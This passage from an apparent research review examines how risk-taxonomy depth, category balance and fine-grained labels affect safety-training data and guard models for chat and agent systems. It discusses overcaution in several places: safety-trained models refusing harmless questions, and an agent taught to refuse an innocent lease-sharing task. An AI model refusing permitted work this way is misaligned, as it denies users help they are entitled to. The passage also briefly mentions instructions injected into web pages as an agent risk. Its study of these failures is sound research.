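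The top row is the cleanest test of depth because Global differs from Baseline only in the levels it draws on. Depth alone failed to help on at least one of the five datasets, but it helped on all five when the pipeline also varied its instructions. A builder who divides the taxonomy further but keeps a single bare prompt for each leaf may therefore gain little.

Davidson and colleagues don't explain the two disappointing results, but some of their other findings suggest possible reasons. In school mathematics, greater variety could make the problems simpler, and the model learned less from simple problems. With 64,000 items, training on the most complex 40% of the data gave a 10% gain in accuracy over training on the least complex 40%. Global may therefore have produced problems that were more unusual but easier.

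The law exams had a different problem, because Gemini itself answered only 57% of the questions correctly. When the full system used Gemini to check the generated items, Gemini rejected 61% of them, compared with 2% to 9% for the cybersecurity and school mathematics tasks. More training data helped only if the items were simple. If narrow categories led to harder legal questions, Gemini probably got more of the answers wrong, and Global had no critic to remove them.

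The same thing could happen with agent scenarios. A narrow category is useful only if the model that writes the desired behaviour can identify the right action. In the lease scenario, a model that treats refusal as the safe choice would train the agent to fail at an innocent task, and a thousand more scenarios from the same leaf would reinforce the mistake.

One cybersecurity result goes against a simple reading of the counting argument, that a small budget favours broad categories. The task was to read the description of a software vulnerability and name the type of weakness behind it. Local, which uses only top-level categories, was significantly weaker with 4,000 and 16,000 items. This makes sense because the answers come from a long list, and a model that has never seen a type of weakness will struggle to name it. An agent may not need the same coverage, since it has to act safely but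 doesn't have to name the specific risk. Accuracy on the naming task rose from 40% before training to about 65% at around 128,000 items and then levelled off, while Gemini scored 70%.

The full system needs up to five times as many model calls per item as Baseline, but Davidson and colleagues argue that a smaller dataset from it is likely to be cheaper overall, because training costs much more than generation. Their argument seems stronger for reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error. In RUBAS, the agent attempts every scenario eight times, so each redundant scenario wastes eight runs. But Simula's training runs used only imitation, and Davidson and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

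### What TreeSynth's models gained

TreeSynth's training results are more favourable. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained two models on its data and on data from a broad prompt with nearly the same wording. They used 100,000 examples of each for mathematics and code, and 4,000 for the stories in SimpleToM. The table shows the percentage of test problems the trained models solved.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, broad prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, TreeSynth | Qwen 2.5 7B, broad prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B, TreeSynth |
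|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.9 | 66.7 | 83.2 | 86.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 | 30.3 | 62.8 | 66.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 45.7 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 44.8 | 50.8 | 59.6 | 62.8 |
| SimpleToM | 46 | 65 | 56 | 82 |

TreeSynth did better in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms. For example, Llama solved seven more of HumanEval's 164 problems. Qwen gained less than Llama on every mathematics and code test, perhaps because it was already much better at most of them.

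Scores improved with more data from TreeSynth but not with more data from the broad prompt. We would expect this if the number of distinct scenarios stops growing once a broad category runs out of new types. The paper also reports gains over human-written datasets and over Evol-Instruct. Those comparisons are weaker evidence about the tree, because the human-written sets had fewer than 8,000 examples and Evol-Instruct was limited in size too, since it depends on them.

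The same results show that a varied dataset can still be bad for training. In competition mathematics, the human-written problems and the Evol-Instruct problems were both much more varied than those from the broad prompt. Qwen scored 54.4% with no training and 62.8% after training on the broad-prompt problems, but only 47.7% after training on the human-written problems and 45.3% after training on the Evol-Instruct ones. The two varied datasets were smaller, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a builder who chose among the three by embedding distance would have picked a dataset that lowered the model's score.

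Like TreeSynth's results on variety, these gains come from trees of one fixed depth. The tests also match the style of problem the tree was built to produce. They therefore don't measure how the model does on kinds of problems the tree left out, which someone building safety scenarios would want to know.

### Balancing examples across harm categories

The next studies are about safety, but they vary how evenly the examples cover a fixed list of categories, not how deep the categories go. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) started from the finding that training a model on ordinary, harmless instructions can weaken its earlier safety training. Mixing in safety examples reduces the damage, and they wanted to know which examples work best.

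The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. A language model had sorted the pool into harm categories. In one condition they drew the safety examples at random, and in another equally from every category. They then attacked the trained models with harmful prompts from the SALAD-Bench benchmark and measured how often the replies were unsafe.

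| Safety examples added | Unsafe replies, random choice (%) | Unsafe replies, balanced choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.73 ± 2.48 | 49.49 ± 1.84 |
| 100 | 38.67 ± 3.32 | 37.06 ± 4.50 |
| 150 | 27.39 ± 3.67 | 23.40 ± 1.08 |
| 250 | 14.36 ± 2.13 | 13.32 ± 1.94 |
| 350 | 10.54 ± 1.40 | 10.69 ± 0.78 |
| 500 | 8.70 ± 0.91 | 8.42 ± 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 7.12 ± 0.88 | 6.37 ± 0.61 |

Pham and colleagues call this diversity of categories "crucial", which seems too strong. Balancing led to fewer unsafe replies on average at six of the seven sizes, so there may well be a small benefit, but the intervals overlap at every size. The number of examples mattered much more. Going from 150 random examples to 250 reduced unsafe replies by 13 percentage points, more than three times the effect of balancing the 150.

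The four-point gap at 150 examples may also be partly luck. If balancing works by including categories that a random sample would miss, it should help most when the sample is small. A category that makes up 2% of the pool has a 36% chance of being absent from 50 random examples, but only a 5% chance with 150. Yet the gap at 50 examples was only slightly more than one point.

Another of their methods gives more suggestive evidence about depth. It picked the most typical examples of each category, those with embeddings closest to the category's average. With 100 examples, this gave 28.6% unsafe replies, against 38.7% for random choice. With 1,000, it did worse than random choice, at 8.7% against 7.1%. The model may learn the basic lesson quickly from a few typical cases and then need variety within each category. That would favour dividing categories further as the number of examples grows.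 But each of these figures comes from a single selection, without an interval, and Pham and colleagues leave finer subcategories to future work.

They also found that it helps to choose examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. Balanced sets of 150 such refusals lowered unsafe replies to 20.4%. This advice has a drawback for agents, because many of their risky tasks begin with an innocent request. Even in the chat models, larger sets of safety examples led to more refusals of harmless questions.

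Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, made diversity one of three principles for a set of just 1,000 safety examples. They collected 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reasoned answer to each, following a written policy for its category, and GPT-4o gave 2,368 of the results perfect marks. To get down to 1,000, the researchers repeatedly removed an example from an overrepresented source and category. The one to go was the example with the highest

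discard score = (share of the data from its source) × (share of the data in its category)

among those where both shares were above average. The final set covers eight broad categories, or 125 examples per category on average, though they are not perfectly even.

Training on this set raised the average safety score of five reasoning models by 40 percentage points, to between 90% and 96%. To find the cause, Wang, Tu and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the examples, which lowered the score by an average of 18.5 points across three of the models. Using examples with lower marks reduced it by an average of 11.9 points across two. They did not run a similar test for diversity, which would have meant training on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the 2,368. This would have taken little compute, since training an 8B model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

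STAR-1 is therefore weak evidence that balance helps, but better evidence that eight broad categories can be enough to do well on standard chat benchmarks, at least when the examples are good. On the two models tested with both datasets, STAR-1 beat SafeChain, a safety dataset 40 times its size, by 20.9 points. Once a model scores 96%, these benchmarks leave little room to detect any benefit from finer categories.

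The models also became more likely to refuse harmless questions. Two of them answered only 68.9% of harmless questions that sounded alarming. Adding as many as 915 harmless variants of the training prompts raised that share to 78.1% but lowered the safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%. A comparison of taxonomies that reported only the safety score would have made the dataset with the added variants look worse.

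### Whether the lesson carries over to missing categories

Taxonomy builders need fewer leaf categories if training on some categories also makes the model safe in others. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, which introduced VLGuard, a dataset for models that read images as well as text. VLGuard has four main harm categories, including privacy.

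One experiment trained two versions of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, each on 500 images from the safety dataset and 5,000 ordinary examples. For one version, the 500 images were drawn at random. For the other, everything related to privacy was removed before the images were drawn. Before safety training, the model answered 73% of the prompts containing unsafe images rather than refusing. The version trained without privacy examples still refused every prompt containing an unsafe privacy image.

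This result covers only one missing category and one model, and refusal may transfer to new categories especially easily. A model that has become somewhat more suspicious in general will refuse more privacy prompts even if it has learned nothing about privacy. When Zong and colleagues trained the model on their safety data without the ordinary examples, the share of harmless questions it answered fell from 91% to 42%. With the 5,000 ordinary examples included, it answered 81%.

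The same paper has a less encouraging result that may be more relevant to agents. Although safety training carried over to a new subject, it hardly carried over to a new form of input. When Zong and colleagues trained the model on text-only safety examples, from the same collection that Pham and colleagues later sampled, it stopped complying with plain harmful requests in text. But it still complied with 85% of harmful requests about harmless images (87% before training) and 87% of harmful instructions presented as pictures of text (90% before).

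Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, tested transfer across many more subjects with a system called SafeMoE. They added small modules called experts to Mistral-7B, each trained on harmful answers from one category. They then trained a router, which chooses two experts at a time, to combine them so that the model gives safe and informative answers. The router learned from 800 safe answers in only four categories: cybercrime, drugs and weapons, economic crime, and psychological harm.

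The smallest version has experts for just those four categories, and the larger ones have 10 and 18 experts. The table shows the average percentage of safe replies across the four categories and across the 15 others that the researchers tested.

| Model | Four categories with safe training answers | 15 other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| 4 experts | 83.5 | 87.3 |
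| 10 experts | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| 18 experts | 90.4 | 91.0 |

The version with four experts was slightly safer in the categories it had never seen than in the ones it had trained on. It also improved on the original model by about the same amount in both groups, so the unseen categories weren't just easier. This is strong evidence that the safety training transfers between broad subjects.

Adding experts helped a little more. Going from 4 experts to 18 raised the score by about seven points in the original four categories, which already had experts, and by less than four points in the others. This would be odd if each expert mainly protected its own category. The additional experts seem to have improved the system generally, perhaps by adding training data and capacity. Nearly all of the gain came from the increase from 4 experts to 10.

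Categories may matter more than this result suggests. Some of the unseen categories are closely related to one of the four, as white-collar crime is to economic crime. All the test questions come from the same dataset, and the model can answer them in much the same way, by giving useful information and leaving out the dangerous part. GPT-4o, which judged the replies, also counted a polite refusal as safe, although the high informativeness scores suggest that the models were not mostly refusing.

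The correct behaviour changes partway down the privacy branch, from refusing a request to carrying it out with more care. The experiments with VLGuard and SafeMoE give some reason to hope that an agent trained to refuse one kind of stalker will refuse another, but not that it will also learn to send Tom's lease without the rest of the thread. If transfer works across subjects but fails across kinds of situation, a builder should create separate categories for situations that call for different actions and can group similar subjects together. This is an extrapolation from chat and image models, and testing it on agents would require holding out both sorts of category from training.

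### Systems that changed many things at once

Some of the most finely divided datasets have produced very good models. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0*, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks of harmful prompts. The best rival, a model nearly nine times its size, scores 87.0.

The report on HaloGuard gives inconsistent results for the larger, 4-billion-parameter model. In the abstract, the model has an average F1 of 92.0 and wrongly flags 3.5% of harmless prompts, while the results tables give 92.1 and 4.7%. The difference in F1 is trivial, but the difference in false alarms changes how the larger model compares with the small one. The abstract says the larger model uses its extra capacity to raise fewer false alarms, but in the tables it raises slightly more than the small model (4.7% against 4.3%) and misses fewer harmful prompts (7.7% against 9.5%).

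Whichever figures are right, they can't show what the 2,940 subcategories contributed, because HaloGuard differs from its rivals in many other ways. In particular, many of the real prompts whose style the pipeline imitates come from the benchmarks' training data, including about 50,000 from WildGuard and 5,000 from ToxicChat. The larger model's biggest leads over the best rival are on those two benchmarks, at 7.3 and 8.9 points. The pipeline excluded the benchmarks' test data, and familiarity with the style can't be the whole explanation, because HaloGuard also leads by 6.4 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is not a listed source, and trails on Aegis even though Aegis is one.

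Someone with the dataset could compare two more training runs of the small model, which took eight hours to train on two GPUs. One run would use records from all the harmful subcategories, and the other would use the same number of records from a random half of them. Testing both models on the omitted half would show how much each subcategory adds to what the model learns from related ones. This would not test depth directly, since every record would still come from a narrow prompt.

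*AgentDoG 1.5* is closer to the subject because it evaluates complete agent runs. It keeps the three lists from the original AgentDoG and adds leaves for coding agents and for agents that work unattended across many applications. Its guard models have between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters and performed comparably to GPT-5.4 after training on only about 1,000 examples.

The original lists already give 1,120 possible combinations, so even without the new leaves there was less than one training example per combination on average. A guard model evidently doesn't need many examples of each combination to reach that standard. But the standard is not very high for fine labels, since GPT-5.4 identified the way an agent failed in only 13.5% of the unsafe runs in ATBench. The developers also selected the thousand training examples with influence functions, which estimate how much each example changes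 a model's predictions, rather than at random. The headline result therefore combines the effects of the taxonomy that guided the pool of examples, the method used to select from it, and the great deal that the base models had already learned about risk.

The developers of *AgentDoG 1.5* also use it as a judge when they train other agents to act safely. It filters the examples those agents imitate and scores their attempts. If such an agent becomes safer, the improvement could come from the scenarios, the judge or the training method. The same problem applies to RUBAS, which combines its grid of risks with a new way of scoring agents and with reinforcement learning.

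RUBAS would, however, be convenient for the missing experiment. Its grid already has two levels of detail, so a builder could generate one set of scenarios from the broad patterns of failure and another set of the same size from their subtypes. Everything after that step, from the tools to the scoring rule, could stay unchanged.

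## Whether training on fine labels improves a safe-or-unsafe decision

Developers can train a guard model to predict fine categories such as "fraud" or "malware" even when the application only needs a safe-or-unsafe decision. A generator may need the category "malware" to produce any malware prompts, but once the prompts exist, labelling them "unsafe" might train the guard as well as labelling them "malware" would.

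To turn fine predictions into a broad decision, the application adds up probabilities. Suppose a guard chooses among four labels and gives a prompt these invented probabilities:

| Label | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | Unsafe | 0.30 |
| Help with malware | Unsafe | 0.25 |
| Advice on avoiding fraud | Safe | 0.40 |
| Ordinary programming | Safe | 0.05 |

The probabilities of the unsafe labels add up to 0.55, so the verdict is "unsafe", even though the most likely label is a safe one. An application that looked only at the top label would let the prompt through. Adding the probabilities assumes that exactly one label is correct. Opir scores its harm categories independently, so a prompt about using malware to commit fraud might score 0.9 for fraud and 0.9 for malware, which add up to 1.8, too high to be a probability.

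The usual training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the prompt really asks for help with fraud, the penalty splits into two parts:

−log 0.30 = −log 0.55 − log (0.30 / 0.55)

1.204 = 0.598 + 0.606

A guard with only two labels would receive only the 0.598 penalty, which comes from uncertainty about whether the prompt is unsafe. The other 0.606 comes from uncertainty about whether it is fraud or malware. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2026) derives this split and tests when the extra penalty makes the safe-or-unsafe decision better or worse.

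### Small image classifiers

Pirovano and colleagues grouped eight classes from standard image datasets into two broad ones. In CIFAR-10, for example, they grouped planes, cars, ships and trucks as vehicles, and dogs, deer, birds and cats as animals. They trained one network on the two broad labels and another on the eight fine ones, summed the second network's predictions within each broad class, and compared the two networks on the broad task. Most of these networks were tiny, with a single hidden layer of ten neurons.

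Training on fine labels worked better than training on broad labels when there was little data, but this reversed as the data grew. The reversal occurred on all four image datasets and on a task that predicts forest type from map data. Adding neurons shifted the advantage back towards fine labels. The better choice seems to depend on the number of parameters relative to the number of training examples, though the ratio at which it changed was different for each dataset.

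With little data, both networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly, but the one with fine labels did better on new images. The extra penalty probably steers the network away from solutions that happen to fit a few examples. With more data, the network with fine labels started making mistakes on the broad task even for its training images. A ten-neuron network has little capacity, and telling cats from dogs uses some of it.

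### Boundary redundancy

The result also depends on which fine classes share a broad class. A network can separate animals from vehicles by detecting paws and wheels, without learning how cats differ from dogs. Pirovano and colleagues call this high boundary redundancy, meaning the fine task requires many distinctions that the broad task does not. If the broad task is instead to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, the network has to tell cats from dogs anyway, so redundancy is low.

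They tested groupings like these on networks with 30 hidden neurons. Fine labels never helped at any dataset size where they expected high redundancy, but helped at every size where they expected low redundancy. With an intermediate grouping, fine labels worked better on smaller datasets and broad labels worked better on larger ones.

Fine labels did help when data was scarce in the eight-class version of vehicles against animals, which the paper also describes as highly redundant, so we shouldn't treat the "never" as a general rule.

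Pirovano and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which they could set the redundancy score, because photographs don't come with one. The dataset consists of points on concentric circles, which alternate between broad class A and broad class B from the centre outwards. If every circle is its own fine class, the boundaries between fine classes are the same as the boundaries between A and B, and redundancy is zero.

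To raise redundancy, they gave some points on each circle the fine label of another circle in the same broad class. Redundancy is the fraction of a circle's points whose fine label differs from the circle's main one. With K circles, each broad class has K/2 fine classes, so the most even mixture gives a redundancy of 1 − 2/K, or 0.75 for the eight circles in the main experiment. Each point keeps its broad label, so only the usefulness of the fine labels changes.

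Accuracy on the broad task fell as redundancy in the fine labels rose. With plenty of data, fine labels kept an advantage over broad labels only when redundancy was low, and with zero redundancy they never did worse.

Pirovano and colleagues found no general way to measure redundancy in real data, but they offer an easily computed proxy, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the broad task. Across different groupings of a clothing-image dataset, this accuracy had a correlation of −0.62 with the gain from fine labels, so fine labels tended to add less when the classifier could already separate the broad classes.

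### Earlier studies that favoured fine labels

Earlier image research was more favorable to fine labels. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained larger networks on either broad or fine labels and tested all of them on the broad classes. The table shows the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

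| Task | Broad labels | Fine labels | Trained on broad | Trained on fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or vehicles | 2 | 10 | 98.42 | 99.20 |
| Twenty groups of animals, plants and objects | 20 | 100 | 85.04 | 85.05 |
| Ten groups of animals | 10 | 50 | 81.42 | 83.44 |
| Dogs or cats | 2 | 10 | 92.68 | 94.67 |
| Fruit or vegetables | 2 | 17 | 89.65 | 93.15 |

Fine labels helped in four of the five tasks and made no difference in the fifth. In the three tasks with two broad classes, a network trained on 40% of the data with fine labels beat one trained on all of the data with broad labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that a builder short of data might do better to relabel existing images than to collect new ones.

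Fine labels roughly halved the errors in classifying images as animals or vehicles, a kind of task where Pirovano and colleagues expect them to help least. Network size probably explains much of the conflict. The networks in the 2019 study had at least 30 parameters per training image, and often hundreds. A ten-neuron network for small greyscale images has about 8,000 parameters, which is less than one per image for datasets larger than that.

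Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Pirovano and colleagues also trained AlexNet, a much larger image network, and found that the trend reversed when parameters greatly outnumbered examples. They don't explain why. In all the convolutional networks they tried, fine labels still did relatively better when redundancy was low, so their explanation based on redundancy seems better supported than the one based on size.

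Whether fine labels help also depends on the type of classifier. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Fradkin in which fine labels helped linear support vector machines but not non-linear ones. A linear classifier can separate two broad classes only with a straight boundary, but training it on several fine classes produces several straight segments that together can approximate a curve. A non-linear classifier can learn a curved boundary without fine labels.

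In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) offer a theory of why fine labels help. In their model, images in a broad class normally share a common feature, and each fine class also has a rarer feature of its own. They prove that a simple network trained on ordinary images with broad labels learns the common feature well but hardly learns the rare ones, so it often fails on hard images where the common feature is missing. With fine labels, the network has to learn the rare features, so it also classifies the hard images correctly.

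Their experiments pretrained a network on either fine or broad labels and then trained it further on the target task. The later training no longer penalised the network for confusing the fine classes, which may be another reason why their results are more favourable. After pretraining on the 21,843 finest labels of a large photograph collection, the network reached 82.5% on a standard test with 1,000 classes. With only 38 broad labels for the same photographs it reached 72.8%, which is worse than the 77.9% it got without pretraining.

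That target task is itself fairly fine-grained. When Hong and colleagues trained a network to sort wildlife photographs into 11 broad groups, errors first fell and then rose as the pretraining labels became finer. The network did very badly when every photograph had its own pretraining label. Random labels were the worst alternative to the biological classification. Labels from automatic clustering worked much better when each cluster stayed within one of the 11 groups than when clusters cut across them.

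### Which distinctions a guard model needs

The image results suggest that a guard model will benefit from some fine labels and not others, though this is an inference from networks that were never given harmful prompts. Distinguishing fraud from malware mostly doesn't help the guard decide whether a prompt is unsafe, since the verdict is the same either way. But it does need to distinguish a request for help committing fraud from a question about avoiding fraud, because those verdicts differ.

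A set of labels that covers both harms and their benign counterparts resembles the grouping of cats and trucks against dogs and cars, because similar items fall into opposite groups. The two fraud labels are close in topic and wording but lead to opposite verdicts, as do a request for malware and a question about removing it.

The theory of common and rare features also suggests that training on fine labels helps. A guard trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels may rely on the alarming words that many harmful prompts share, and miss harmful prompts that don't contain them.

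Some projects divide only the unsafe side. *GLiGuard* (2026), a guard model that also predicts harm categories, had GPT-4.1 assign one of 14 categories to each unsafe example, while every safe example was automatically labelled "benign". This saves money on labelling. But if a guard predicted these 15 labels and added up the probabilities of the harm labels to reach a verdict, safe examples would carry no more penalty than in plain safe-or-unsafe training, and all the additional training would go into telling harms apart. That helps with reports and with sending a prompt to the right reviewer, but it seems the least promising way to improve the verdict. Opir, which has 24 leaf categories for safe content, and HaloGuard, whose labels combine a verdict with a policy area, at least divide both sides.

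### What guard-model projects report

The largest reported gain comes from labels that make finer distinctions in the degree of risk rather than its topic. For SafeAtlas-VL, Wang and colleagues ran three existing guard models on each request and reply, then used the pattern of their votes to assign one of five risk levels. At the lowest level, all three models labeled it safe. At the highest, all three labeled it unsafe. The three levels in between represent disagreement among the models.

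They then trained guards of three sizes on different versions of these labels and averaged the F1 scores over 11 tests of unsafe content. Guards trained on binary labels scored between 67.8 and 68.3, and guards trained on five levels scored between 77.9 and 78.7. The best version also used the order of the levels to produce a risk score from 0 to 100 and reached 80.4 to 81.2.

Ten points is a large difference, but the two versions differ in more than their labels. The binary version discarded the three middle levels, so those guards never trained on the borderline examples, which probably teach the most about where the line between safe and unsafe falls. A fairer binary version would keep every example and split the scale at one point. Wang and colleagues also gave the risk score an advantage by choosing a separate cut-off for each benchmark.

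Still, graded labels could plausibly improve the verdict. Each level marks a different degree of unsafety, so telling levels apart is relevant to the verdict in a way that telling fraud from malware is not. The same experiment doesn't test the effect of SafeAtlas-VL's 15 harm categories, because the versions it compares differ only in how they use the levels. The largest guard chose the right category for 76.7% of the benchmark examples that had one. Its most common mistakes were labeling unfair content as toxic and labeling fraud as a violation of personal property, neither of which necessarily changes the verdict.

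*AgentDoG* doesn't show whether fine labels improve the safe-or-unsafe verdict either. It treats the verdict and the diagnosis of an unsafe run as separate tasks, and reports results for them under separately named models. Its 4B model gave the right verdict on 92.8% of the runs in the early ATBench, against 61.6% for the general model it started from, but the paper doesn't compare matching guards trained with and without the fine labels.

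Stepanov and Smechov report results for Opir models trained on several tasks, including harm categories, and for others trained only on safe or unsafe labels. The multi-task models score higher in some comparisons and lower in others. The table gives the average macro F1 over 12 safety tests.

| Opir models | Several tasks | Safe or unsafe only |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.805 | 0.624 |
| Multilingual | 0.686 | 0.720 |

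Neither row is a fair test of the labels, because the models in each pair have different base networks and the multi-task model had about twice as many training examples. In the multilingual row, the more surprising of the two, the binary model did better on 10 of the 12 tests despite having less data, so fine labels evidently don't guarantee better safe-or-unsafe decisions.

*AgentDoG2* (2026) trains a single guard to give the verdict and the three fine labels together. In reinforcement learning, a correct verdict has a weight of 0.4 and each correct fine label 0.2. The guard must also name the source of risk in safe runs where the agent met a danger and handled it properly. An instruction injected into a web page can therefore be labelled as the source in both safe and unsafe runs, which should discourage the guard from treating the presence of danger as a failure. This is a sensible choice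 because the source label doesn't determine the verdict, so the guard still has to learn to judge what the agent did about the danger.

At all five model sizes, the *AgentDoG2* models were more accurate than their AgentDoG 1.5 counterparts, by 0.3 to 10.2 percentage points averaged over three benchmarks. But F1 for unsafe runs fell slightly at the three largest sizes. The new models also have different training data and no longer write out their reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the fine labels, though they may have contributed to the gains.

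### From image networks to language models

The image networks of Pirovano and colleagues learned everything from their training images. A guard model usually starts as a language model already trained on a lot of text about fraud and malware. Fine labels may therefore teach it less, because it can already distinguish the two, but they may also take up less of its capacity. Either effect would weaken the pattern found in small networks. Pirovano and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind language models, to future work.

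The ratio of parameters to data is also hard to apply to guard models. The larger HaloGuard model has about 3,200 parameters per training prompt. That ratio is closer to AlexNet's, where the trend reversed, than to a ten-neuron network's. A simple rule such as "use fine labels when data is scarce" would therefore be risky for these models.

Failure labels also overlap more than image labels such as "cat" and "truck". Several can fit the same agent run, and the extra penalty then applies to a partly arbitrary choice between them.

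A builder can also give fine labels partial weight. Pirovano and colleagues suggest multiplying the extra penalty by a factor β of at most 1, though they did not test this. With β = 0.5, the total penalty for the fraud prompt above would be 0.598 + 0.303 = 0.901. Training the same guard on the same examples with β set to 0, 0.5 and 1 would isolate the effect of the fine labels on the verdict. None of the comparisons between published guards isolates this effect.

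## How to decide where to stop dividing

Someone building a risk taxonomy has to decide, for each category, whether to divide it again. Most published rules for when to stop come from other tasks, such as sorting research papers or defining word senses, and their results don't show how well they would work for training agents. The rules also measure different things, so a division can easily satisfy one rule and fail another.

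### Fixed depths and minimum counts

The simplest rule is to choose a depth in advance and stop every branch there. Simula's users specify a depth for each tree, and TreeSynth also has a maximum depth. *Enriching Taxonomies Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that deepens an existing taxonomy by at most one level. The builder only needs to calculate how many leaves the chosen depth would produce and compare that with the budget.

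Little evidence supports any particular depth. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026), which describes a system that builds taxonomies of customer feedback, found that three levels worked best. But the system writes the leaves first and then groups them, so changing the depth only changes the number of headings above the same leaves. Human raters found three levels easiest to browse, but ease of browsing hardly matters when a model writes the scenarios.

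A fixed depth can also force a category to divide when there is nothing to separate. *SC-Taxo* (2026) describes a taxonomy of papers on compressing AI models in which an existing method put a single, redundant subcategory, "offline knowledge distillation", under "knowledge distillation". SC-Taxo merged the subcategory into its parent. In a scenario tree, a lone subcategory narrows the prompt without adding an alternative, so it probably reduces variety.

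Another rule is to divide a category only if it holds enough items. *TaxoAdapt* (Kargupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to assign conference papers to categories, and divides a category further if it has more than 40 papers and the tree has not reached its maximum depth. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (2025) uses two similar conditions. Language models that judged TaxoAdapt's trees scored them well, but those scores compare whole systems, so they aren't evidence for the threshold of 40.

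Forty papers show that researchers care about a topic, but a generator can write 40 scenarios for almost anything. A builder should therefore count distinct situations. After a pilot, a reader can group the scenarios that teach the same lesson and note how many situations appeared exactly once. The chance that the next scenario will be new is then roughly

situations seen exactly once / scenarios written

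If 60 scenarios contain 12 different situations, and three of those situations appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 5% of further scenarios (3 out of 60) will contain a new situation.

A low count can mean that a narrow category has no more distinct scenarios, or that the generator keeps repeating a few stock scenarios in a broad one. To tell which, the builder can write a few scenarios for each proposed child category and check whether they include situations missing from the parent's scenarios. Counts also don't measure severity, so a rare but disastrous kind of mistake might never get its own leaf.

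Kargupta and colleagues use a second count to find missing categories. If more than 40 papers belong under a category but fit none of its children, the system adds new children. A builder could do the same with reports of real incidents. This check is a useful addition to any stopping rule because the other tests apply only to divisions that somebody has already proposed.

### Whether the scenarios differ

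A builder can also choose to divide a category only if scenarios from different children differ more from each other than the parent's scenarios do. To test this, the builder generates an equal number of pilot scenarios from the parent and from each child. The category passes if the average embedding distance between scenarios from different children is larger than the average distance among the parent's scenarios.

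The experiments with Simula and TreeSynth support using such a measure, since finer categories did increase the distance between examples. But the bar is very low. Suppose the parent's scenarios already fall evenly into k children, with an average distance W within each child. In a large sample,

P = W/k + (1 − 1/k) × B

so B exceeds P whenever it exceeds W, by however little. A leaf for leases and a leaf for invoices would probably pass. The builder should therefore require a clear margin, and check that it is much larger than the margin from shuffling the scenarios between the children at random.

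The silhouette score is a common way to express the margin. For each scenario, let a be its average distance to others in its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which approaches 1 for well-separated groups and 0 for groups that run together. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, use it to build trees of the skills that a benchmark tests. At each node they try two clusters, then three, and so on, and keep the division with the highest score. This can find the best way to divide a category, but not whether to divide it, because a single cluster has no silhouette score.

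Useful groups can have fairly low scores. The groupings TaxCE used for its taxonomies scored between 0.31 and 0.38, so a builder who required a score of 0.7 might never divide anything. Embeddings can also miss a difference in how the agent should act.

### Whether the right behaviour differs

To test whether two proposed child categories differ, the builder can write a scoring rule for each and then swap the rules. For "forwarding a whole thread", the rule might be that the agent sends the requested file and nothing else. If this rule also gives the right verdict on scenarios about sharing a whole folder, the two categories cover much the same behavior. The builder can measure the difference as the share of verdicts that become wrong after the swap.

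The builder should do the same with benign counterparts, which *HaloGuard 1.0* argues can be defined only for a narrow harm. If two child categories need different counterparts, that is a reason to separate them.

The evidence for this rule is indirect. Safety training in chat and image models carried over well between subjects but poorly to a new form of input. Fine labels helped small image classifiers most when similar items belonged to opposite classes. The rule still seems the best test to apply first to agent scenarios, because it concerns what the agent has to learn.

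If categories were divided only when the right action for the agent differs, the taxonomy would merge too much. An agent should refuse to help with arson and with fraud, but a single category called "requests to refuse" would probably yield hundreds of scenarios about the few crimes the generator produces most often. The test works better lower in the tree, once the main subjects have separate branches. It also requires agreement on the right action, and reviewers may disagree about whether an agent should ask the user first or simply go ahead.

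### Merging until annotators agree

The best-documented rule based on labelling comes from *OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006), a project that labelled word meanings in a large collection of text. The dictionary database WordNet lists 22 senses of the verb "drive", many of them hard to tell apart. The project's linguists grouped such senses into broader ones. One group for "drive" covers operating or travelling in a vehicle, and another covers forcing something into a position, such as driving a nail or driving somebody mad.

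For each word, the procedure was:

1. A linguist groups the senses and writes definitions and examples.
2. Two people independently label a sample of 50 sentences.
3. If they agree on at least 90%, the project uses the groups for full annotation. Otherwise, the linguist revises the groups and the annotators try again.

*Number or Nuance*, by Brown, Rood and Palmer, adds that the project made at most two revisions and then used the third version whatever its score, so the 90% was a target more than a guarantee. By 2009 the project had grouped about 2,000 verbs, with agreement of at least 87%.

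Hovy and colleagues report that annotators became at least three times as productive. A program trained on the grouped verb senses reached 86.3% accuracy, about 10% higher than in earlier work with the ungrouped senses, although some of that gain comes from having fewer senses to choose from.

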